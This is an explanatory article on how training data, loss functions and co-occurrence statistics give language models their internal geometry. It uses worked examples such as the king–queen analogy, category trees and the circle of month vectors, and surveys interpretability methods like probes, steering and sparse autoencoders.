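# How training data and training methods shape the internal representations of language models

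## What are internal representations, and what would explain them?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. To get from the text to the probabilities, the network computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers have found patterns in them that nobody designed. For instance, the vectors (lists of these numbers) for the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes this circle as one of several regular shapes that appear in models of different designs.

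An internal representation is, roughly, a pattern in a model's intermediate numbers that stands for something, such as a month, a language or the mood of a review. These are the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, has mostly examined finished models. Explaining where a pattern came from also requires studying the text and procedure used to train the network.

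### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Suppose the input is "Two months after March comes". A fixed program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a set vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so this text becomes about five tokens.

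Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its embedding. The length of the list, d, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. "March" starts with the same embedding whether the text is about the calendar or the March on Washington, because the embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Models add information about word order separately, using different methods.

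The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layer ℓ makes two additions:

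$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the layer's attention part, and FFN is its feed-forward part. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions, and researchers can measure each part's contribution separately.

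Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads that work side by side, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. For position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

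$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, converts the average back to length d and adds it to the stream at position i. In the example, a head with large weights on "Two" and "March" would bring information about both to the last position, "comes", where the prediction takes place.

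The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function g (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix: $\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h)$. Each number that comes out of g is the activation of one neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern matches. For example, neurons that respond to "March" together with "two later" could add a vector that favours "May".

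After the last layer, the network compares the final vector $h_L$ with one stored vector $u_w$ for each token w in the vocabulary. The dot products become probabilities through the softmax function:

$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h_L)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h_L)}$$

"May" gets a high probability when $h_L$ has a larger dot product with the vector for "May" than with the vectors for other tokens, so the arrangement of the vectors directly affects the predictions. To produce longer text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

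### What training does

All the matrices above consist of weights, numbers that start out random. Training sets them by running the model over existing text and comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where θ stands for all the weights together and N for the number of predictions. If the text does continue with "May" and the model gave "May" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. Lowering the average loss is the same thing as raising the probability that the model assigns to the whole body of text.

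Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of text, the training program calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

The formula scores only the output probabilities and does not refer to circles, months or anything else inside the network. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that many different settings of the weights can reach about the same loss, although the resulting networks compute their answers differently and may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. An explanation of the internal structure therefore has to include the training text, the architecture and the course of training as well as the loss.

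Developers train a chatbot in stages, and a structure in the finished model may have formed in any of them. Pretraining applies the loss above to a very large body of text and uses most of the data. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. The ratings may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the methods developers use to make models behave as intended mostly work by changing the effective training data, and so influence internal structure indirectly.

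### Finding features and changing them

The list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input is an activation. A feature is a property of the input that activations encode, such as the text's being in French. (The word has a second use, in which it names the structure inside the network and not the property; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it that way.)

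Researchers look for features in the residual stream along directions rather than in single coordinates, because the individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, with matching rotations of the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A direction is a vector u of length one. The extent of an activation h along it is the dot product u·h, which is a weighted sum of h's coordinates. For example, reviews that praise a film might score high along some direction, and hostile reviews low. A feature has a linear representation when a weighted sum like this recovers its value.

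The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature: $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The weaker form covers only some features, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. One direction is not enough for the months of the year, because it cannot put all twelve in order and also keep December beside January. The months can instead be placed on a circle, with month number $m$ at the angle $2\pi m/12$. Each position then takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of that angle, and each number can have its own direction.

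Researchers often find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. For sentiment, they collect activations for sentences labelled positive or negative, fit a plane between the two groups and check its accuracy on sentences they held back. They then use the vector perpendicular to the plane as the sentiment direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may also learn to do the task itself, and Ferrando and colleagues describe controls for this, such as training a second probe on randomised labels.

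Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations as it runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha u$, where α sets the strength. With a negative α on the sentiment direction, a positive review might turn negative halfway through. Ablation removes information from the activations. Researchers can replace an attention head's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs or with its value on another input, or they can delete a single direction by computing $h - (u \cdot h)u$. After deleting the sentiment direction, they might check whether the model can still continue a review in its original tone. Using zeros is risky because it can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and the resulting errors then reveal little about how the network normally works.

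Probes need labels, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The $d_k$ are the dictionary's directions, the $z_k$ are their strengths, and b is a constant vector. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large total strength, which drives most of the $z_k$ to zero. For instance, one direction might be active only on the names of months. Neither term measures whether the language model itself computes with that direction, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) treats this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

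### When a pattern counts as a representation

Fields differ over what counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usage in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. In the loosest usage, which is common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to be in a form that later stages could use. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process the signal much further before a simple readout could recover that identity. The strictest usage requires the state to actually influence what the system does.

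*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) takes a practical position close to the strict end, and its definition is a good one to work with. A pattern of activity represents some content to the extent that we can reliably decode the content from the pattern, and changing the pattern changes behaviour as we would expect from that content. For the months, a probe would have to recover "March" from an activation's position on the circle. If someone then moved the activation to June's position, the model should complete "Two months after March comes" with "August". A garbled answer would not count, since almost any large change to an activation disrupts the output.

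Decoding on its own sets a low bar. In Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), a state R carries information about a feature z whenever their mutual information is above zero:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition is that knowing z makes R at least slightly less uncertain. Many things meet this condition. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets for a person who navigates by it, because their route depends on what it shows about the streets. Nothing they do depends on its information about the ink. If they only used the map to soak up spilled milk, nothing they did would depend on its information about the streets either.

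Barez and colleagues caution that a direction passing both tests may be only one of several structures the model uses to encode the same concept.

### Three causal questions about the circle

If a probe finds the month circle in a model, we still don't know what in training produced the circle, what it does in the computation, or whether it matches a cause in the world. Biologists have long separated similar questions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour from its evolutionary history, among other things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his scheme to neural networks.

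The circle could come from how people write about months, from the loss, from the architecture or from the training procedure. To find out which, researchers have to compare training runs, because studying the finished network more closely will not settle the question. For example, they can remove certain sentences from the training text, train again and check whether the circle still forms. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and argues that most research addresses only the "how". Saphra also warns that a structure may be vestigial, a leftover from early training that no longer matters to the finished model. Explaining how a structure arose therefore doesn't show that the finished model uses it.

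The circle's shape would suit arithmetic on months, because moving five months ahead is a turn of 150 degrees from any starting month. Karkada and colleagues mention the suggestion that models exploit this. But a model could also get its answers from memorised pairs without using the circle. Steering and ablation can help distinguish these cases, up to a point. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an effect on behaviour shows only that a component matters, not which operation it performs. To establish the operation, researchers have to work out in advance what else in the network should change if their account is right, and what should stay the same.

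It is harder to judge from inside the model whether the circle matches anything in the world, because the model received only text. The seasons recur because the Earth orbits the Sun, and they affect what people write in and about each month. The circle could reflect that cycle, or it could reflect habits of writing dates that have little to do with the seasons. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or merely features of text. Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can assume a match, because a network may solve its task with quantities quite unlike the ones that generated its training data. On their view, a structure inside a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, but testing them takes evidence from outside the model. That evidence is easy to find for months, because people already know the calendar. For a model trained on scientific data whose causes are unknown,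 getting it may take a new experiment.

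## How do word co-occurrences fix the positions of word vectors?

It is easiest to work out how training produces a structure in models much simpler than a transformer. A word embedding model gives each word one vector, which stays the same in every sentence. It learns these vectors only from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear within a few words of each other. The best-known such model is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Its vectors became famous because adding and subtracting them can complete analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen", although nothing in the training procedure refers to analogies.

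### From counts to dot products

Word2vec training pairs each word in a text with each of its neighbours and adjusts the two words' vectors to raise their dot product $x$. It also pairs each word with $k$ randomly drawn words and lowers those dot products. The model treats $1/(1+e^{-x})$ as the probability that a pair came from the text rather than the random draw.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this procedure aims at. Take one pair of words, i and j. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding them together in the text, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate frequencies, so that $P_iP_j$ is how often they would meet by chance. The model's odds that the pair is real are $e^x$. The loss is lowest when these odds equal the actual ratio of real pairs to random ones, which is $P_{ij}/(k P_iP_j)$. Taking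 logarithms gives

$$x = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. If two words appear together seven times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 7, or 1.95.

This formula holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its ideal value. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. A real model can therefore only approximate the ideal values, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation it learns. One possible approximation is the least-squares fit to the table of PMI values, but most pairs of words never appear together, which makes their PMI minus infinity, and the fit then depends mostly on rare pairs that carry little meaning.

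Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, got around this by simplifying the loss before solving it. They replaced word2vec's loss with its Taylor approximation for small dot products. One pair's share of the loss then becomes, up to a constant factor,

$$P_{ij}\left(\tfrac{x^2}{4} - x\right) + P_iP_j\left(\tfrac{x^2}{4} + x\right)$$

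This is a parabola in x, and its lowest point is at

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{2\,(P_{ij} - P_iP_j)}{P_{ij} + P_iP_j}$$

M* is zero when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when less often. Since $M^* = 2\tanh(\mathrm{PMI}/2)$, it is close to the PMI when the PMI is near zero and levels off as the PMI moves further from zero. A pair that never appears together has an M* of −2, rather than the PMI's minus infinity.

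Karkada and colleagues also weighted the pairs so that each counts equally, which roughly imitates word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words such as "the". If W is the table of word vectors, with one row per word, the loss is then a constant plus a multiple of $\lVert WW^\top - M^*\rVert^2$. Training therefore amounts to finding vectors whose dot products are as close as possible to the entries of M*.

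Linear algebra has a standard answer to that problem. An eigenvector of M* is a list φ with one number per word, which keeps its pattern when multiplied by M* and only changes in size, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue means that words with the same sign in the list tend to appear together and words with opposite signs tend to avoid each other. The best d-dimensional vector for word i is

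$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right)$$

using the d largest eigenvalues, which have to be positive. Rotating all the vectors together changes no dot product, so the solution fixes the shape of the arrangement and leaves its orientation open.

The simplifications lower accuracy only slightly. Karkada and colleagues compared the methods on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional vectors, and scored the vectors on a standard set of analogies. Ordinary word2vec got 68.0% right. Vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M*, without training, got 66.3%. The least-squares fit to the PMI got 8.4%.

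### Four words worked out

A small invented example shows where the geometry comes from. Suppose M* has these values:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| queen | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| man | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| woman | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A value of 1.5 means that two words occur together about 4.5 times as often as chance would predict, and 0.5 means about 1.7 times as often. A value of −0.5 means about 0.6 times as often, and −1.5 means about 0.22 times. "King" and "queen" share royalty, "king" and "man" share gender, and "king" and "woman" share neither.

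Two patterns account for the whole table. Let r be +1 for the royal words and −1 for the others, and let g be +1 for the male words and −1 for the female ones. Every entry is then $r_ir_j + 0.5\,g_ig_j$. For "king" and "queen" this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both patterns are eigenvectors: multiplying the table by r gives 4r, and multiplying it by g gives 2g. Scaled to length one, each eigenvector has entries of ±1/2, so the coordinates are $\sqrt{4}/2 = 1$ for royalty and $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ for gender:

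- king (1, 0.71)
- queen (1, −0.71)
- man (−1, 0.71)
- woman (−1, −0.71)

Then king − man + woman = (1 + 1 − 1, 0.71 − 0.71 − 0.71) = (1, −0.71), which is exactly the vector for "queen".

In this table, king − man + woman equals "queen" exactly because one possible pattern has an eigenvalue of zero. That pattern is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man". It would represent an effect of being royal and male together, beyond the separate effects of being royal and being male. If its eigenvalue were positive, the pattern would add a third coordinate to the word vectors, and king − man + woman would differ from "queen" in that coordinate.

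### Which components come first

The same analysis gives the order in which the model learns the components. If the vectors start out very small, the squared size y of a component with eigenvalue λ follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y\,(\lambda - y)$$

Growth is slow while y is tiny, then fast, and it stops when y reaches λ. The fast rise happens at about time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\lambda/y_0)$, where $y_0$ is the starting size. In the four-word example, with $y_0 = 0.0001$, royalty appears at about time 2.6 and gender at about 5.0. Between those times, the model separates royal words from common ones but gives "king" and "queen" almost the same vector.

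Karkada and colleagues prove this for vectors that start out lined up with the eigenvectors. For small random vectors, they derive it by dropping terms that become negligible, and leave a fully rigorous proof to later work. When trained on Wikipedia, the real word2vec followed the predicted steps fairly closely, with some mixing between components. Its first three components corresponded to people's names, government and geography, and a later one to war. The words nearest the hundredth component included "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", with no visible theme.

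Stopping the training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions, since both leave out the weaker patterns. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports the same order, strongest first, in a model that predicts the next token. With the cross-entropy loss that language models use, the components kept growing instead of levelling off, but their order stayed the same. These findings don't settle whether the exact formulas also hold for a transformer's attention layers.

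### When analogies hold

Words in a real vocabulary differ in far more than two attributes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by d attributes, such as whether it is royal or whether it is a noun or an adjective, each with the value $\alpha^k = +1$ or −1. Its central assumption is that each attribute independently multiplies the rate at which two words co-occur by its own factor. In the simplest case, the factor is $1+s_k$ when two words agree on attribute k and $1-s_k$ when they differ.

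Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

This has the same form as the four-word table, with one pattern per attribute and none for combinations of attributes. Analogies are then exact however strong or weak each attribute is, provided the vectors have enough dimensions. The raw co-occurrence ratio doesn't have this property. With two attributes, and with a and b equal to +1 where the words agree and −1 where they differ, it expands to

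$$(1+s_1a)(1+s_2b) = 1 + s_1a + s_2b + s_1s_2\,ab$$

and the last term is a combination pattern. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the difference on Wikipedia with 19,544 standard analogies: vectors built from the logarithm beat vectors built from the raw ratio. M* lies between the two, much nearer the logarithm, so for word2vec-type models the result is approximate.

In terms of text, the condition is that replacing "king" with "queen" changes the frequency of every neighbouring word by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman". No real text meets this condition perfectly. For example, "bee" appears more often near "queen" than near "king", but there is no comparable difference between "woman" and "man". Korchinski and colleagues note that their model also does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank". However, in a simulation with twelve attributes, the analogies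 still worked well when they kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added random noise to the counts.

In real embeddings, the vectors that lead from one word to its counterpart are only roughly parallel. Karkada and colleagues compared these vectors across a whole relation, such as the one between verb forms like "went" and "going", and found one shared direction plus what looked like random noise. A few strong components made up most of the shared direction, and for the verbs, several of these related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions to the embeddings at first captured more of the shared direction, then added mostly noise.

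### Why analogies survive the deletion of word pairs

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether word2vec learns relations such as that between "king" and "queen" from sentences that contain both words. For each relation, they removed every sentence containing both words of any pair from a web corpus of 3 billion tokens, then retrained the model. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as "king" and "woman". The table shows the percentage of analogies for which the right word ranked first.

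| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two listed words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family members | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 |
| Male and female words | 48.0 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Average of six relations in the Google test set | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 |

Because removing sentences also leaves less text about each word, Chiang and colleagues ran versions in which they replaced every deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. The results changed little. Scores on family analogies were 82.0% after the milder deletion and 72.9% after the harsher one.

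Direct pairings between two words are only a small part of the evidence about either one. In the corpus, "king" occurs 220,958 times but occurs together with "queen" only 5,498 times. The rest of the evidence about "king" comes from its other neighbours, which might include "throne", "his" and "reign".

If 400 words carried the two attributes of the earlier example at the same strengths, with a hundred words of each kind, the eigenvalues would be 400 for royalty and 200 for gender, because every word adds to them. Deleting all sentences that pair a word with its opposite-sex counterpart would change one entry in each row of M* from 0.5 to −2. This change cannot move any eigenvalue by more than 2.5, and it hardly turns the leading eigenvectors. With only four words, the eigenvalues are 4 and 2, and the same deletion would ruin the analogy.

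Korchinski and colleagues prove a general version, in which the eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words and the disturbance grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number. The deletion does leave behind extra, weak components, which can spoil analogies in vectors with very many dimensions. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues extend the argument to attributes that vary continuously, such as time of year.

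The argument explains the small losses in the table better than the large one. Accuracy on world capitals fell by more than a third, so the deleted sentences did contribute to it. When the question was "Australia", "Canberra" and "Spain", Madrid dropped to fifth place, and Barcelona and Valencia ranked highest. The model could still find large Spanish cities, but it had lost some of the evidence about which one is the capital.

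The usual analogy test doesn't allow the three words in the question as answers, so a model can sometimes succeed simply because "queen" is the closest other word to "king". Many relations also produce hardly any parallel structure. On the full text, Chiang and colleagues' model got 3.3% right for animals and their shelters (horse and stable, ant and anthill) and 2.9% for wholes and their parts. Perhaps relations like these don't correspond to an attribute that affects neighbouring words in the same way for every pair.

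### Category trees

Lists of independent attributes also leave out nested categories, such as owls within birds within animals. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the geometry of these category trees from the single assumption that words closer together in the tree co-occur more often. They measured closeness as the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories. On average, M* fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps n, and the fitted curve was $M^* \approx 1.97\,e^{-1.24n}$. This gives about 0.57 for a word and its parent category, 0.17 for two words with the same parent, and close to zero for words four steps apart.

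Seven words can form a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Swapping "bird" and "fish" changes no distances in the tree, so it leaves M* unchanged, as does swapping the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch. This symmetry allows only two kinds of eigenvector. Some have the same value for every word at a given level, so they vary only with how general a word is. Others are positive on one side of a single fork, negative on the other side and zero everywhere else.

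With the fitted curve, the largest eigenvalue for this tree is 3.5, and it belongs to a pattern that varies only by level. The pattern that separates plants from animals has the next largest, 2.7, and the patterns that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have 1.8 each. Higher forks get larger eigenvalues because they contrast larger groups, so more pairs of words contribute. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for regular trees whenever co-occurrence falls steadily with distance. Given how components grow in training, a word2vec-type model should also learn to separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish.

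To test the predicted geometry, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of fifteen words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word. They compared the leading components predicted by the theory with those of actual word vectors, using the first component, then the first two, and so on, so the score depends on the components' order as well as their patterns. They tested word2vec-type vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. Output vectors are the stored vectors that the model compares with its final activation. Both sets matched the theory much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words.

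That is good evidence that Gemma's output vectors contain the tree in roughly the predicted form. The evidence covers only words that have one meaning among the candidates and are a single token in Gemma's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how Gemma handles a word in context. Shuffled words are also an easy comparison to beat, since any theory that groups birds with fish and flowers with trees would do better than chance.

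### Two explanations of the same geometry

Kiho Park and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation, based on what the directions in a language model should be able to do. As Nava and Wyart describe it, moving an activation along a concept's direction should make the model more likely to express that concept and leave unrelated ones alone. Changing "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the text is about an animal at all. It follows that the vector for birds should be the vector for animals plus a refinement at right angles to it:

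$$(\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

where each ℓ is a concept's vector, estimated from the words that belong to it. Park and colleagues found angles close to this in a language model.

Nava and Wyart repeated the measurement on Gemma and on artificial vectors that they computed from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone. The angles were close to 90 degrees in both, but far from 90 degrees when they paired concepts with the wrong parents. Nobody had trained the artificial vectors to support any operation, so angles near 90 degrees can't show that a language model has developed a special mechanism for hierarchies.

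Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model but did not arise because it is useful. Their results don't quite establish this for Gemma. They show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry in simple vectors and that Gemma has a similar geometry, but Gemma's could still have another cause. The two explanations could also both be true, since co-occurrence is about where the structure came from and usefulness is largely about what it allows the model to do.

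One could distinguish the two explanations by testing cases where their predictions differ. The co-occurrence theory predicts small departures from right angles even without noise, and their size depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. Park and colleagues' argument implies exact right angles, so if Gemma's departures matched the predicted ones tree by tree, that would favour co-occurrence. Another test could use words that often appear with words from outside their category. Whales, for example, are mammals, but a good deal of text probably mentions them alongside fish.

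Retraining a language model on an altered corpus would be a more decisive test. Researchers could make the names of birds appear mostly near the names of plants, while keeping the sentences that say birds are animals. If the vectors for birds moved to the plant side, pairwise counts would be the likely cause. If the vectors stayed with the animals, the model must be learning the hierarchy from more than which words appear together. Researchers could then test Park and colleagues' claim about function directly by steering the retrained model from "bird" to "fish" and checking whether the probability of words for animals in general stays the same.

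## Why do months form a circle and years a curve?

In the "king" and "queen" example, royalty and gender have two values each. The time of year has more values, and some are closer together than others. May is close to April, further from March and furthest from November. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues worked out the vectors for words that differ in their position in time or space.

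The argument starts from a regularity in text. Relative to chance, January occurs with February about as often as November does with December. If the same holds for every pair, M* (the table of co-occurrence values that determines the word vectors) depends only on the gap between two months:

$$M^*_{ij} = C(\text{gap between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Moving both months forward by the same amount then leaves the value unchanged, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane checked this on 17 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced each pair's value with the average for all pairs with the same gap, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs.

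### Four seasons worked out

Four seasons are enough to show how the symmetry produces a circle. Suppose M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| summer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| autumn | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| winter | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

This table has four eigenvectors. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1.4, but it gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have the eigenvalue 1.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.2. Scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates:

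- spring (0.77, 0, 0.22)
- summer (0, 0.77, −0.22)
- autumn (−0.77, 0, 0.22)
- winter (0, −0.77, −0.22)

The first two coordinates put the seasons in order on a circle of radius 0.77, with winter next to spring. The third moves them alternately up and down by a small amount. The circle is round because its two patterns have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues must match because shifting one pattern by a season gives the other, and the shift leaves the table unchanged.

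### From seasons to months

The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine wave and a sine wave, read at four points. With twelve months, we can try a cosine wave that repeats k times a year. Multiplying it by M* gives, for month m,

$$\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+s)}{12} = \left[\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k s}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12}$$

where s runs over the gaps to all twelve months. The sine terms cancel because a gap forwards has the same co-occurrence as an equal gap backwards. The wave therefore keeps its shape, and the bracket is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. This works for any C at all. The waves are always the eigenvectors, and C only determines their sizes. Apart from the fastest wave, which alternates from month to month, each frequency gives month m two coordinates:

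$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_k}{12}}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k m}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k m}{12}\right)$$

Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For an exponential, the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of the wave that repeats $k$ times a year is approximately proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the number of half-years over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). This eigenvalue shrinks as $k$ grows, so the once-a-year wave has the largest one, and the two leading principal components show a circle.

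The twice-a-year wave comes next. According to the formula, its eigenvalue is always more than a quarter of the once-a-year wave's, so it is never negligible. As a third coordinate, it bends the circle up twice and down twice, like the rim of a Pringle. In Storan and colleagues' data, the once-a-year pair had eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the twice-a-year pair had 0.88 and 0.76. With perfect symmetry, the two values in each pair would be equal.

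### Years have ends

Historical years don't wrap around, so the waves have to fit a line with two ends. Karkada and colleagues show that when co-occurrence decays exponentially with the time between two years, every eigenvector φ satisfies the equation of a vibrating string, $\phi'' = -k^2\phi$, apart from an added constant. The solutions are again sines and cosines, but the conditions at the two ends set their frequencies, which are no longer whole numbers.

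For example, take the years 1700 to 2020 and suppose that co-occurrence falls by a factor of e every 160 years. The theory then gives these coordinates on the first two components, up to an overall scale:

| | 1700 | 1780 | 1860 | 1940 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.73 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Second component | −0.54 | −0.02 | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.54 |

The first component separates early years from late ones and the second separates the middle years from both ends, so together they form an arch. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions, so a plot of any two components shows a looping curve like those an oscilloscope draws from two signals. Vectors trained on Wikipedia follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because so many articles discuss the war years that their co-occurrence with other years depends on more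 than the time between them.

Statisticians knew about the arch long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) measured how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted differently in 2005. They used an exponential to reduce the weight of large differences, and the resulting plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Their analysis shows that horseshoes arise when items have an underlying order but only the distances between close neighbours are accurate.

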